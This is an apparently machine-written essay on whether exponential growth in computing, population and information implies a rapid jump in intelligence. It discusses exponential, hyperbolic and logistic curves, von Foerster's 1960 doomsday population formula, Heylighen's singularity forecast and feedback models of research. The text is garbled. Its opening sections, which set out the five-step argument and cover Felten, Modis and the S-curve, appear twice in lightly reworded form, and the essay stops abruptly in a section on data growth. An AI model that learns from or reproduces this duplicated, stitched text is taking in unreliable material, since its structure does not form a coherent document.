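# Does exponential growth in information and technology imply a rapid jump in intelligence?

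## The argument from growth trends to a jump in intelligence

Proponents of the argument from growth start with something that has risen quickly and regularly, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the volume of published science or average scores on intelligence tests. They conclude that a fast transition is likely, meaning a move from roughly human-level to far higher intelligence within years rather than generations. Many of them call this the "technological singularity", after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in 2005 with a forecast of human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045 (summarised in Fortune, 2026).

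A recent version comes from the head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and is climbing a "long arc of exponential technological progress". Statements like this usually leave most of the reasoning out. Written in full, it has five steps:

1. Some quantity, such as computing power or knowledge, grows exponentially or faster.
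2. Intelligence depends on that quantity.
3. The returns are high: each doubling of the quantity raises intelligence a lot.
4. No limit is near, either on the quantity or on what it can do for intelligence.
5. So intelligence will soon rise very fast.

Critics seldom deny that something has grown. Some reject step 4 because they expect saturation, the levelling off of a trend as it nears a limit. Others accept that the trend will continue but reject step 3, because they think each doubling brings little improvement. A third group disputes step 2 because they doubt transfer, the carrying over of a gain on one measure to tasks that the measure does not contain. They think the growing quantity may improve skill at particular tasks but not general capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The conclusion needs every step, so a proponent must answer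 all three groups. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, judged that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage a year, so that the doubling time stays the same. If $X_0$ is the starting amount and $d$ the doubling time, then

$$X(t) = X_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

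The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, a self-declared sceptic about the singularity, used a savings account to illustrate exponential growth in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2018). At 1% interest, the account doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and computing power doubles in 18 months, according to the rule of thumb Felten used.

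All three are exponential, but nobody would call the first an explosion. In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten remarked that his account would never make him suddenly and unimaginably rich. A deposit of $100 earns a dollar in the first year and about two dollars a year 70 years later, and the balance always takes 70 years to double. Knowing that a quantity grows exponentially therefore tells us very little about how soon anything dramatic will happen. For that we need the growth rate and some reason to care about the level the quantity will reach.

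Charts of exponential growth are misleading because they seem to show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb, but this bend comes from the choice of axis. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its line on a chart that runs up to 1,000 stays near the bottom until about year 7 and then rises steeply. On a chart that runs up to a million, the same line looks flat until about year 17. On a logarithmic axis, where each step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, the line is straight. Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, noted that the apparent moment of take-off is always "just about now". Altman wrote that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but he does not think this hurts his case. His description is correct, and it means that the impression of being about to enter a steep climb is no evidence of being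 at a special point in history.

Hyperbolic growth is a different matter. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date $T$:

$$X(t) = \frac{C}{T-t}$$

The quantity doubles whenever the time left until $T$ halves. If $T$ is 100 years off, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that 12.5. This curve does have a special date, which does not depend on how anyone draws the chart. The formula gives an infinite value at $T$, but nothing physical becomes infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg treated such a date as a sign that the formula will stop applying before then because some factor left out of the model takes over. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity, which also contains infinities of this kind.

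The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts exponentially, slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$X(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-a(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the midpoint, where growth is fastest, and $a$ sets the steepness. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) based his case against Kurzweil on this formula. He argued that growth in nature is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, so every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He calculated that the exponential does not exceed the S-curve by 15% until the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for a further sevenfold rise. In his example, an exponential fits cumulative oil production in the United States from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two separate only after that.

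Nearly a century of data could not reveal the ceiling on oil, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is poor evidence either that a limit is near or that none is. Ceilings are also hard to estimate directly. Modis projected that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population, then added that it would be unreasonable to expect the figure to stay so low forever. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on AI forecasts, replies that everyone knows trends end and that what matters is when. It argues that for someone who knows nothing else about a trend, the median guess should be that it will last about as long again as it already has. I find no flaw in that as a default, but the spread around the median is wide, and the rule estimates only how long the trend will last, not how much intelligence it will produce.

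## The argument from growth trends to a jump in intelligence

Proponents of the argument from growth start from something that has risen quickly and regularly, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the volume of published science or average scores on intelligence tests. They conclude that a fast transition is likely, in which intelligence goes from roughly human level to far higher within years rather than generations. Many of them call this the "technological singularity", after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in 2005 when he forecast human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045 (summarised in Fortune, 2026).

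A recent version comes from the head of the AI company OpenAI. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and is climbing a "long arc of exponential technological progress". Statements like this usually leave most of the reasoning out. Written in full, it has five steps:

1. Some quantity, such as computing power or knowledge, grows exponentially or faster.
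2. Intelligence depends on that quantity.
3. The returns are high: each doubling of the quantity raises intelligence a lot.
4. No limit is near, either on the quantity or on what it can do for intelligence.
5. So intelligence will soon rise very fast.

Critics seldom deny that growth has occurred. Some reject step 4 because they expect saturation, in which a trend levels off as it nears a limit. Others accept that the trend will continue but reject step 3, because they think each doubling brings little improvement. Still others attack step 2 because they doubt transfer, the carrying over of a gain on one measure to tasks that the measure does not contain. In their view, the growing quantity may improve only skill at particular tasks and not general capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The conclusion needs every step, so a proponent must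 answer all three objections. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, judged that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage a year, so that the doubling time stays the same. If $X_0$ is the starting amount and $d$ the doubling time, then

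$$X(t) = X_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published in 2018 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates exponential growth with a savings account. Its author, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, is a self-declared sceptic about the singularity. At 1% interest, the account doubles in about 70 years. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and computing power doubles in 18 months by the rule of thumb Felten used.

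All of these are exponential, but the savings account is not an explosion. Felten remarked in his next post for Princeton CITP that it would never make him suddenly and unimaginably rich. A deposit of 100 dollars earns one dollar in the first year and about two dollars a year seven decades later, and the balance always takes the same 70 years to double. To tell how soon anything dramatic will happen, one needs to know the growth rate as well as the fact that growth is exponential, and to have some reason to care about the level the quantity will reach.

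Charts of exponential growth mislead on this point because they seem to show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb. Where the climb appears to start depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its line on a chart that runs up to 1,000 stays near the bottom until about year 7 and then rises steeply. On a chart that runs up to a million, the line looks flat until about year 17. On a logarithmic axis, where each step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, the line is straight. Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, noted that the apparent moment of take-off is always "just about now". Altman, who does not think this hurts his case, wrote that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He is right about the curve, so the impression that a steep climb lies just ahead is not evidence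 that we are at a special point in history.

Hyperbolic growth is a different matter. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date $T$:

$$X(t) = \frac{C}{T-t}$$

The quantity doubles whenever the time left until $T$ halves. If $T$ is 100 years off, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the one after that 12.5. Here $T$ is a special date however the chart is drawn, though nothing physical becomes infinite then. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treated such a date as a sign that the formula will stop applying before then, because some factor left out of the model takes over. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity, which also contains infinities of this kind.

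The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts exponentially, slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$X(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-a(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the midpoint, where growth is fastest, and $a$ sets the steepness. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) based much of his case against Kurzweil on this formula. He argued that natural growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, so every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. He calculated that the exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, which means the ceiling is still more than seven times the current level. In his example, an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two separate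 only after that.

If nearly a century of data could not reveal the ceiling on oil, then a straight line on a logarithmic chart is poor evidence either way about whether a limit is near. Ceilings are also hard to estimate. Modis expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, but added that it would be unreasonable to expect the figure to stay so low forever. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on AI forecasts, gives a rule for people who know only a trend's age: their median guess should be that it will last about as long again as it already has. That is a sensible default, but the spread around the median is wide, and the rule covers only how long the trend will last, not how much intelligence it will produce.

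### One input trend, three futures

Suppose an input such as computing power doubles every two years for 20 years. After these ten doublings, it is 1,024 times as large. The effect on intelligence depends on how intelligence varies with that input.

If each doubling of the input adds 10 points to some score, the score rises by a steady 5 points a year, so its growth is linear. If capability is proportional to the square root of the input, it grows 32-fold over 20 years, doubling every four years, which is still exponential but at half the rate of the input. Or capability may have a ceiling. The last column of the table assumes a logistic curve that starts at 1, would double every four years without a limit, and cannot exceed 8.

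| Year | Input | Points gained, at 10 per doubling | Capability as square root of input | Capability with a ceiling of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 40 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 256 | 80 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 100 | 32 | 6.6 |

The input column is the same in every case. The square-root case and the case with a ceiling are hard to tell apart after four years, but they differ by a factor of about five after 20 years.

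Felten thinks the first future is the realistic one, and his evidence comes from computer chess. Chess strength is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. From the 1980s to 2018, the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites a 2022 study in which Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and the institute considers it evident that they did not.

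The chess result weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program that gains a fixed number of points each year improves its odds against an unchanging opponent exponentially. Whether returns are "low" depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

Slow, steady gains can also produce a fast transition. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", a model he draws from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People barely notice the early progress. Then the machines pass through the narrow human range and keep improving. If 30 points separated an average adult from the most able, as in the example above, a machine gaining 5 points a year would close that gap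 in six years without accelerating. So the chess evidence is stronger evidence against an explosion than against a quick passage from ordinary to superhuman ability.

### What an IQ score measures

IQ measures rank, so it is not the missing scale. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, the norm group, and converts their raw scores (the number of items each person got right) so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the average and better than about 84% of the norm group, while a score of 130 is two above and better than about 98%.

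This procedure does not set a true zero. An IQ of 0 would be a very low rank, nearly seven standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. Without a true zero, ratios have no meaning, so someone with an IQ of 130 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 65. If the publisher had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 700 and about 267, a ratio of 2.6. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. An IQ of 200, supposedly double the average, would belong to about one person in 76 billion if scores followed the bell curve that far out, and no norm group could establish it.

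The average IQ of a population cannot grow exponentially, because publishers reset it to 100 with each new norm group. Average raw scores did rise from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, but this rise, called the Flynn effect, shows up only when people take old tests or researchers apply old norms. Phrases such as "a thousand times more intelligent" cannot be translated into IQ points, so those who use them ought to name another measure.

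IQ also differs from general capability. The test samples a limited set of tasks, and psychologists treat the score as evidence of broader ability because people who do well on those tasks tend to do well on many others. Machines need not show the same pattern. A century ago, people considered quick mental arithmetic a sign of intelligence, but a pocket calculator now beats everyone at it and can do nothing else. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted a definition of intelligence that doesn't use humans as the yardstick, the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is roughly the ability to reach one's goals in many different settings with few resources. This definition fits the idea of general capability well, but it doesn't include a test or units of measurement.

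In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that any system can be assigned an intelligence value, but acknowledges that a critic might reject this assumption. He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition does not require the intelligence scale to have a zero point, but it still assumes that distances along the scale are meaningful.

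### Accelerating change and self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2007) separated two claims that are both called the singularity. "Accelerating Change" is the claim that technology speeds up its own progress. Its strong form adds that this progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. "Intelligence Explosion", which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is the claim that a mind able to improve its own intelligence will use each improvement to make the next. The modest forms of the two claims support each other, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's growth rate of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that those machines will not help improve computers faster.

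In his essay, Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve". He also writes that AI may let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, in which case the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". If research speeds up that much, the curve will not keep its old doubling time.

A long record of growth is evidence about accelerating change, but Sandberg doubted that it could support or refute an intelligence explosion. The record describes a process already under way, whereas the explosion would begin only when some future system starts to improve itself. Chalmers argued without a growth curve that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI more able than any human, and that this will lead to superintelligence, unless disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention intervenes. He thought software was the main bottleneck and called hardware trends a poor guide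 to dates. But he still drew on trends for timing, finding it natural to expect each later stage "within decades" partly because of the way computer technology always advances.

Self-improvement adds feedback, because a gain in intelligence speeds up the process that produces further gains. In a simple example from Chalmers that considers only speed, computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and human-level AI systems take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Growth becomes hyperbolic instead of exponential, with infinitely many doublings in four years. The example assumes that design requires only thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments, and Chalmers notes that physical law would stop the series at some point.

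Feedback alone does not guarantee this result. Sandberg reviews a general equation in which the growth of knowledge $X$ depends on the knowledge already there:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

The constant $g$ sets the pace of growth, and the exponent $\varphi$ sets the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when $\varphi = 1$ and slower than any exponential when $\varphi < 1$. When $\varphi > 1$, growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and $\varphi = 2$ gives the hyperbola described earlier. Felten made the pessimistic assumption that designing better machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time $T$ then grows like $T \log T$, only slightly faster than linearly, even though the machines are improving themselves throughout.

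The argument therefore depends heavily on whether feedback has ever been strong enough to push growth above the exponential. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments under the Princeton CITP post. He pointed out that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and later 1%.

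## The population curve and Heylighen's 1997 forecast

The rising growth rates that Christiano cited had already led three researchers to forecast an infinite population by a date that has now passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The year came from the data, but the exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, according to the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

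### A formula for human numbers

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Write $N$ for the number of individuals and $a$ for the yearly growth rate:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN$$

A constant $a$ gives exponential growth. If $a$ falls as $N$ rises, because the animals compete for food and space, the population follows an S-curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes grow roughly this way. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that in humans $a$ rises with $N$, because people communicate and can therefore form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may be better at overcoming hazards and raising living standards. In that case, the population follows a hyperbola.

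They checked the idea against 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that they suspected of merely repeating another. The best fit was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. Since 0.99 is so close to 1, the growth rate is very nearly proportional to the population. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) gives the constant as $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ per person per year, which means that each additional billion people adds half a percentage point to annual growth. Three billion people grow at 1.5% a year, and six billion at 3%.

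The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I of England to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All these margins assume that population would keep following the same curve, and the forecast failed because it didn't.

The authors wanted population growth to stop and proposed cutting the birth rate by about half. They expected technology to go on feeding everyone, as it had for a hundred generations, so that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Their forecast was a warning about what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two millennia.

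### When growth left the curve

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The growth rates are those the formula requires. The 2023 population is the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses, and the earlier populations are rounded.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7% |
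| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.06 | 26% |

Writers date the break anywhere from the 1960s to 2000 because some look at the growth rate and others at the total population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The total fell behind the formula much later. It was above the formula's figure in 1960, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that it was still above it at the halfway point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom UA.News also cites, says the total began to lag in about 1993.

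So the forecast looked accurate for some thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). A total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so anyone who checks a growth forecast only against the total will notice the change late.

Population growth stopped following the hyperbola because people had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of room. Parents had less reason to want large families as more children survived, schooling and contraception spread, and pensions replaced the support of grown children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, which is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues had called for.

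This is an awkward precedent for the argument from growth. Population growth slowed because people came to want fewer children, while farmland and living space, where someone in 1960 would have looked for a limit, were still plentiful. The medical progress that had sped up growth by keeping children alive helped bring about that change. Forecasters still disagree about when the population will peak and at what size. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), while Yakovenko, who modifies the hyperbola so that it turns down near its singular date, gets a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

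### Heylighen's straight line to zero

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen knew about the slowdown when he drew a wider conclusion from the same curve. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page that he wrote in 1997 and revised in 2002, he begins by arguing that nobody can predict particular inventions, but that large statistical quantities rise with surprising regularity. These include wealth, life expectancy, intelligence, productivity, and the speeds at which people transmit and process information. He thought most of them grow exponentially and a few grow faster than that.

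Intelligence does not belong on that list as it stands, because the usual evidence that it has risen is IQ scores, which have no true zero and so cannot measure percentage growth.

Heylighen looked for quantities that grow faster than exponentially by plotting their inverses (1 divided by the quantity). Suppose a population is 1 billion in 1830, 2 billion in 1930 and 4 billion in 1980. The inverses are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The inverse falls by 0.5 in the first hundred years and by 0.25 in the next fifty, which is the same rate, so the points lie on a straight line. If the line is extended, it reaches zero in 2030, when the population would become infinite. The inverse of an exponentially growing population halves at equal intervals, so its curve flattens out and never reaches zero.

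Heylighen's line for world population reached zero at about 2035. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives about 2040, from a refitted curve that agrees well with the data before 2000, and Yakovenko gives 2030. Yakovenko also describes an earlier attempt by Johansen and Sornette, who tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000. Each date gave a usable fit, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Even assuming hyperbolic growth, they could not determine the date to within two decades from two thousand years of data.

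The inverse plot also makes a large error look small. The actual population of 8.06 billion in 2023 has an inverse of 0.124. The line in the example above gives 0.035 for that year, or nearly 29 billion people. On a chart that runs from 0 to 1, the gap between the two points is less than a tenth of the chart's height.

Heylighen did not expect an infinite population. He wrote that the slowdown in population growth "itself is a revolutionary event", since it broke a trend as old as human history. On this reading, the zero marks a change of some kind, so a levelling off would confirm the forecast as well as an explosion would. The forecast is therefore hard to refute and supports few conclusions about intelligence. Korotayev (2022), who studies long-run growth mathematically and accepts the hyperbola for the period before the 1970s, sees no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration near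 the singular date.

For technology, Heylighen relied on a chart by Peter Peeters that plots the delay between a dozen fundamental discoveries and their practical application against the year of application. The points follow a downward line that reaches zero in 2000. A delay cannot be negative, so the trend had to end by then regardless of what happened in science. Heylighen warned that a dozen points are few and that instant application would not make progress infinite. Peeters had used the same method on historical crises. The method identified the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974 but missed the Second World War, and Heylighen put "predict" in quotation marks.

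Heylighen was also cautious about his own dates. He called such models metaphors and saw little point in arguing over 2029 or 2035, because different choices of variable and data range can produce different dates or none. Yet he concluded that several trends reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century and that a fundamental transition is therefore likely. His warning weakens that conclusion, because if an analyst can move the date by choosing the variable, a cluster of dates may reflect those choices. The trends also depend on one another, since more people means more scientists and more discoveries.

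Heylighen had a theory to explain the curves. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Future of Humanity*, he and Cliff Joslyn criticised futurologists for naive extrapolation and offered "metasystem transition" instead. This is a step in evolution at which separate systems become parts of a new whole with a level of control above them, as cells did when they formed animals. According to the theory, the level below grows explosively while the new one emerges. Heylighen and Joslyn believed that human thought is now in that phase and that the next level will be a "global brain", a superhuman intelligence formed by society as a whole. The theory explains why growth might speed up before a transition, but it doesn't specify a unit of intelligence or a growth rate, so the population curve can't support or refute it.

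### Whether information escapes the limits to growth

Against objections based on the population figures, Heylighen argued that intelligence, information and innovation are abstract, so they do not run into the "limits to growth" that come from exhausting finite resources. He thought they could reach values that are infinite for all practical purposes.

This is partly right, because using an idea does not use it up. A billion people can apply the same cure or proof, and a billion more can do so at no loss to the discoverer. But people store information in brains, books and chips, and using it takes energy. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, counts an inflow of energy and the processing of information among the basic requirements of every complex adaptive system. He expects growth in any one environment to follow an S-curve until the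 system finds a new environment.

LePoire mentions that a human brain runs on only 20 watts, while computers need far more energy and are less complex, which suggests that the physical limit on intelligence per watt is well above what present machines deliver. If computing could still grow a millionfold, that would be about 20 doublings, which would take 30 years at one doubling every 18 months and 300 years at one every 15 years. A physical limit rules out infinite growth, but a fast transition needs only a large finite rise, and a limit this high would leave room for one.

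One weakness in Heylighen's exemption is that people have done the innovating until now, and their number did reach a limit. The best explanation of hyperbolic growth ties the growth of knowledge to the size of the population.

### More people, more ideas

The explanation is a loop. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and they in turn have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this loop in 1993, in a paper that *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) lists among its references, and David Roodman took it up again in 2020. Yakovenko writes it as two equations, in which $F$ stands for knowledge, technology and everything else that helps people thrive:

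$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{F\,N}{C_F} \qquad\qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{N\,F}{C}$$

In the first equation, population grows at a rate proportional to knowledge, and in the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. The constants $C_F$ and $C$ scale these rates. Together, the equations make the growth rate of population rise with population, as von Foerster and colleagues assumed. Once the population is large, the solution is a hyperbola.

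The feedback need not be strong. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a similar assumption, as an approximation that holds while the effect of population on productivity is still small. Its formula for the date of infinity is

$$t_c = t_0 + \tau \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{K y_0}\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the population at the start, $\tau$ is the time it would take to grow about 2.7-fold without feedback, and $K$ is the strength of the feedback. If $K y_0$ is 0.01, infinity is 4.6 growth times away. Make the feedback a hundred times weaker and the wait only doubles, to 9.2. A defender of the loop can therefore concede that the effect was tiny for most of history. What the defender needs is for it to last.

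Economic history also fits the loop. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from year 1 to 1973 followed an even steeper curve than population, inversely proportional to the square of the time left until the date when the curve becomes infinite. If that date is about the same for both curves, output per person rose in proportion to population, as one would expect if larger populations invent more.

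### How much weight the ancient figures can bear

The formula appears to fit the historical data very closely. Korotayev (2017) calculated that it accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world population from 1000 to 1970, using estimates by McEvedy and Jones and by the US Bureau of the Census.

The main statistical objection is that the early population figures, such as those for the year 1000, are reconstructions rather than counts. Historians estimate them from scattered records and assumptions about how many people the land could feed, then fill the gaps with smooth growth. Part of the curve's smoothness may come from this method. Estimates by different people also often rest on the same few records, so 24 estimates provide less evidence than 24 independent measurements would, even after von Foerster and colleagues had removed the obvious copies.

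The 99.6% score doesn't reflect this problem because the score depends mostly on recent centuries. The formula gives 187 million people for the year 1000 and 3.3 billion for 1970. An error of 100 million in the figure for 1000 would be more than half of that year's total but only 3% of the 1970 total, so it would barely change the score. Nearly any curve that stays low for centuries and then rises steeply at the right time will score well.

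Better tests give less support to a single growth law. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later fits gave exponents between 0.7 and 1, although it still describes the 1960 formula as the best description of roughly the first 290 years of the industrial age. Yakovenko analyzed data going back to 10,000 BCE and found several growth regimes. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every three thousand years. It then accelerated gently until about 1700, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. It followed the steep hyperbola that points to 2030 only after 1700. The 1960 formula gives 16 million people for 10,000 BCE, against 4.5 million in his data. His early figures are also reconstructions, so the exact breaks between regimes are somewhat uncertain.

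If he is roughly right, the hyperbola describes three centuries, and he attributes its onset to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. That weakens the case for a law of accelerating growth throughout history. It is also evidence against assuming that trends only break downwards. A forecaster with perfect data in 1690 who extended the existing curve would have predicted about 0.8 billion people today, and would have dated infinite population eleven centuries later than the growth of the next three hundred years implied.

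### The broken loop and artificial researchers

The loop works only if better technology leads to a larger population. For most of history it did, because better harvests meant that more children survived. When richer societies began to have fewer children, additional wealth no longer led to more people.

If the population $N$ stays constant, Yakovenko's second equation becomes ordinary exponential growth, with knowledge increasing by the same percentage every year. The end of the population explosion should therefore slow progress from hyperbolic to exponential without stopping it. If the population later shrinks, the yearly percentage increase falls too.

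In *1960* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes 1960 as the year humanity cancelled its singularity. He adds that AI might bring the singularity back, because AI could turn money into researchers. The audio version (SSC Podcast, 2019) opens with his warning that the essay is very speculative and that most of the good ideas are Christiano's.

In the equations, artificial researchers take the place of people. Suppose their number is proportional to $F$, because a richer and more advanced society can afford more of them, and suppose each one adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to $F^{\psi}$. Then

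$$\frac{dF}{dt} \propto F \cdot F^{\psi} = F^{1+\psi}$$

This is the feedback equation that Sandberg reviews, with $\varphi = 1 + \psi$. If $\psi = 1$, as Yakovenko assumes for people, growth is again hyperbolic. If $\psi$ is negative, growth is slower than exponential, which would happen if the easy discoveries had already been made and each researcher added less than before. The loop could also run faster than it did with people, because a child takes two decades or more to become a scientist, while a copy of a program needs only a computer.

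The population record cannot establish the value of $\psi$ for machines. It shows at most that the loop once worked with human minds, during a period when knowledge made each mind more productive. It also does not show that machines can replace researchers at every stage, and any stage that still needs people would hold back the rest. Models of automated research address both problems.

### Quantities that are about to peak

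For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Heylighen, to comment on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had forecast superhuman intelligence within decades. One of the thirteen who did, Alexander Chislenko, observed that people naturally pay most attention to the quantities "that are just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends. Futurists had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had since moved on to computer memory and speed.

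One reason to expect this is mathematical. An S-curve rises fastest at its midpoint, just before it begins to slow, so people who pick the quantity with the most spectacular current growth will often choose one near that point. *Doomsday* appeared in November 1960, within a few years of the peak in population growth. But the pattern can't reliably predict what any particular trend will do. The number of transistors on the best chips was still rising in 2022, 24 years after Chislenko had put computing next in line.

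Vinge agreed with the remark but made an exception for computing. He argued that powerful computers plausibly have a special connection with superhuman intelligence, which population and energy do not, so there is an objective reason to watch hardware. He also described a way he could be wrong, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In that case, the best achievable software would improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of hardware would add the same small amount, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

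Vinge said he would expect the singularity if programmers turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, but would bet on Murphy's law if they went on engineering large systems in the old deterministic way. Neural networks fit the first description fairly well, since developers train them on examples instead of programming them rule by rule. But Vinge's test concerns how people build software, and the logarithm could still hold for trained software.

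## The growth of information and of scientific knowledge

Heylighen thought that information could grow without meeting a physical limit. "Information" can mean the data on the world's hard drives, the papers scientists publish or what people have learned from either. Data have doubled every two to four years in recent decades, while publications have taken 14 to 24 years to double. Knowledge has no agreed unit of measurement, but one team that devised an index for it found that it grows by about the same amount each year, which is linear rather than exponential growth.

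### Data produced and data kept

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Two-way communication capacity grew by 28% a year and doubled in under three years. Storage capacity grew by 23% a year and doubled in a little over three years. Broadcasting capacity grew by only 6% a year and took 12 years to double.

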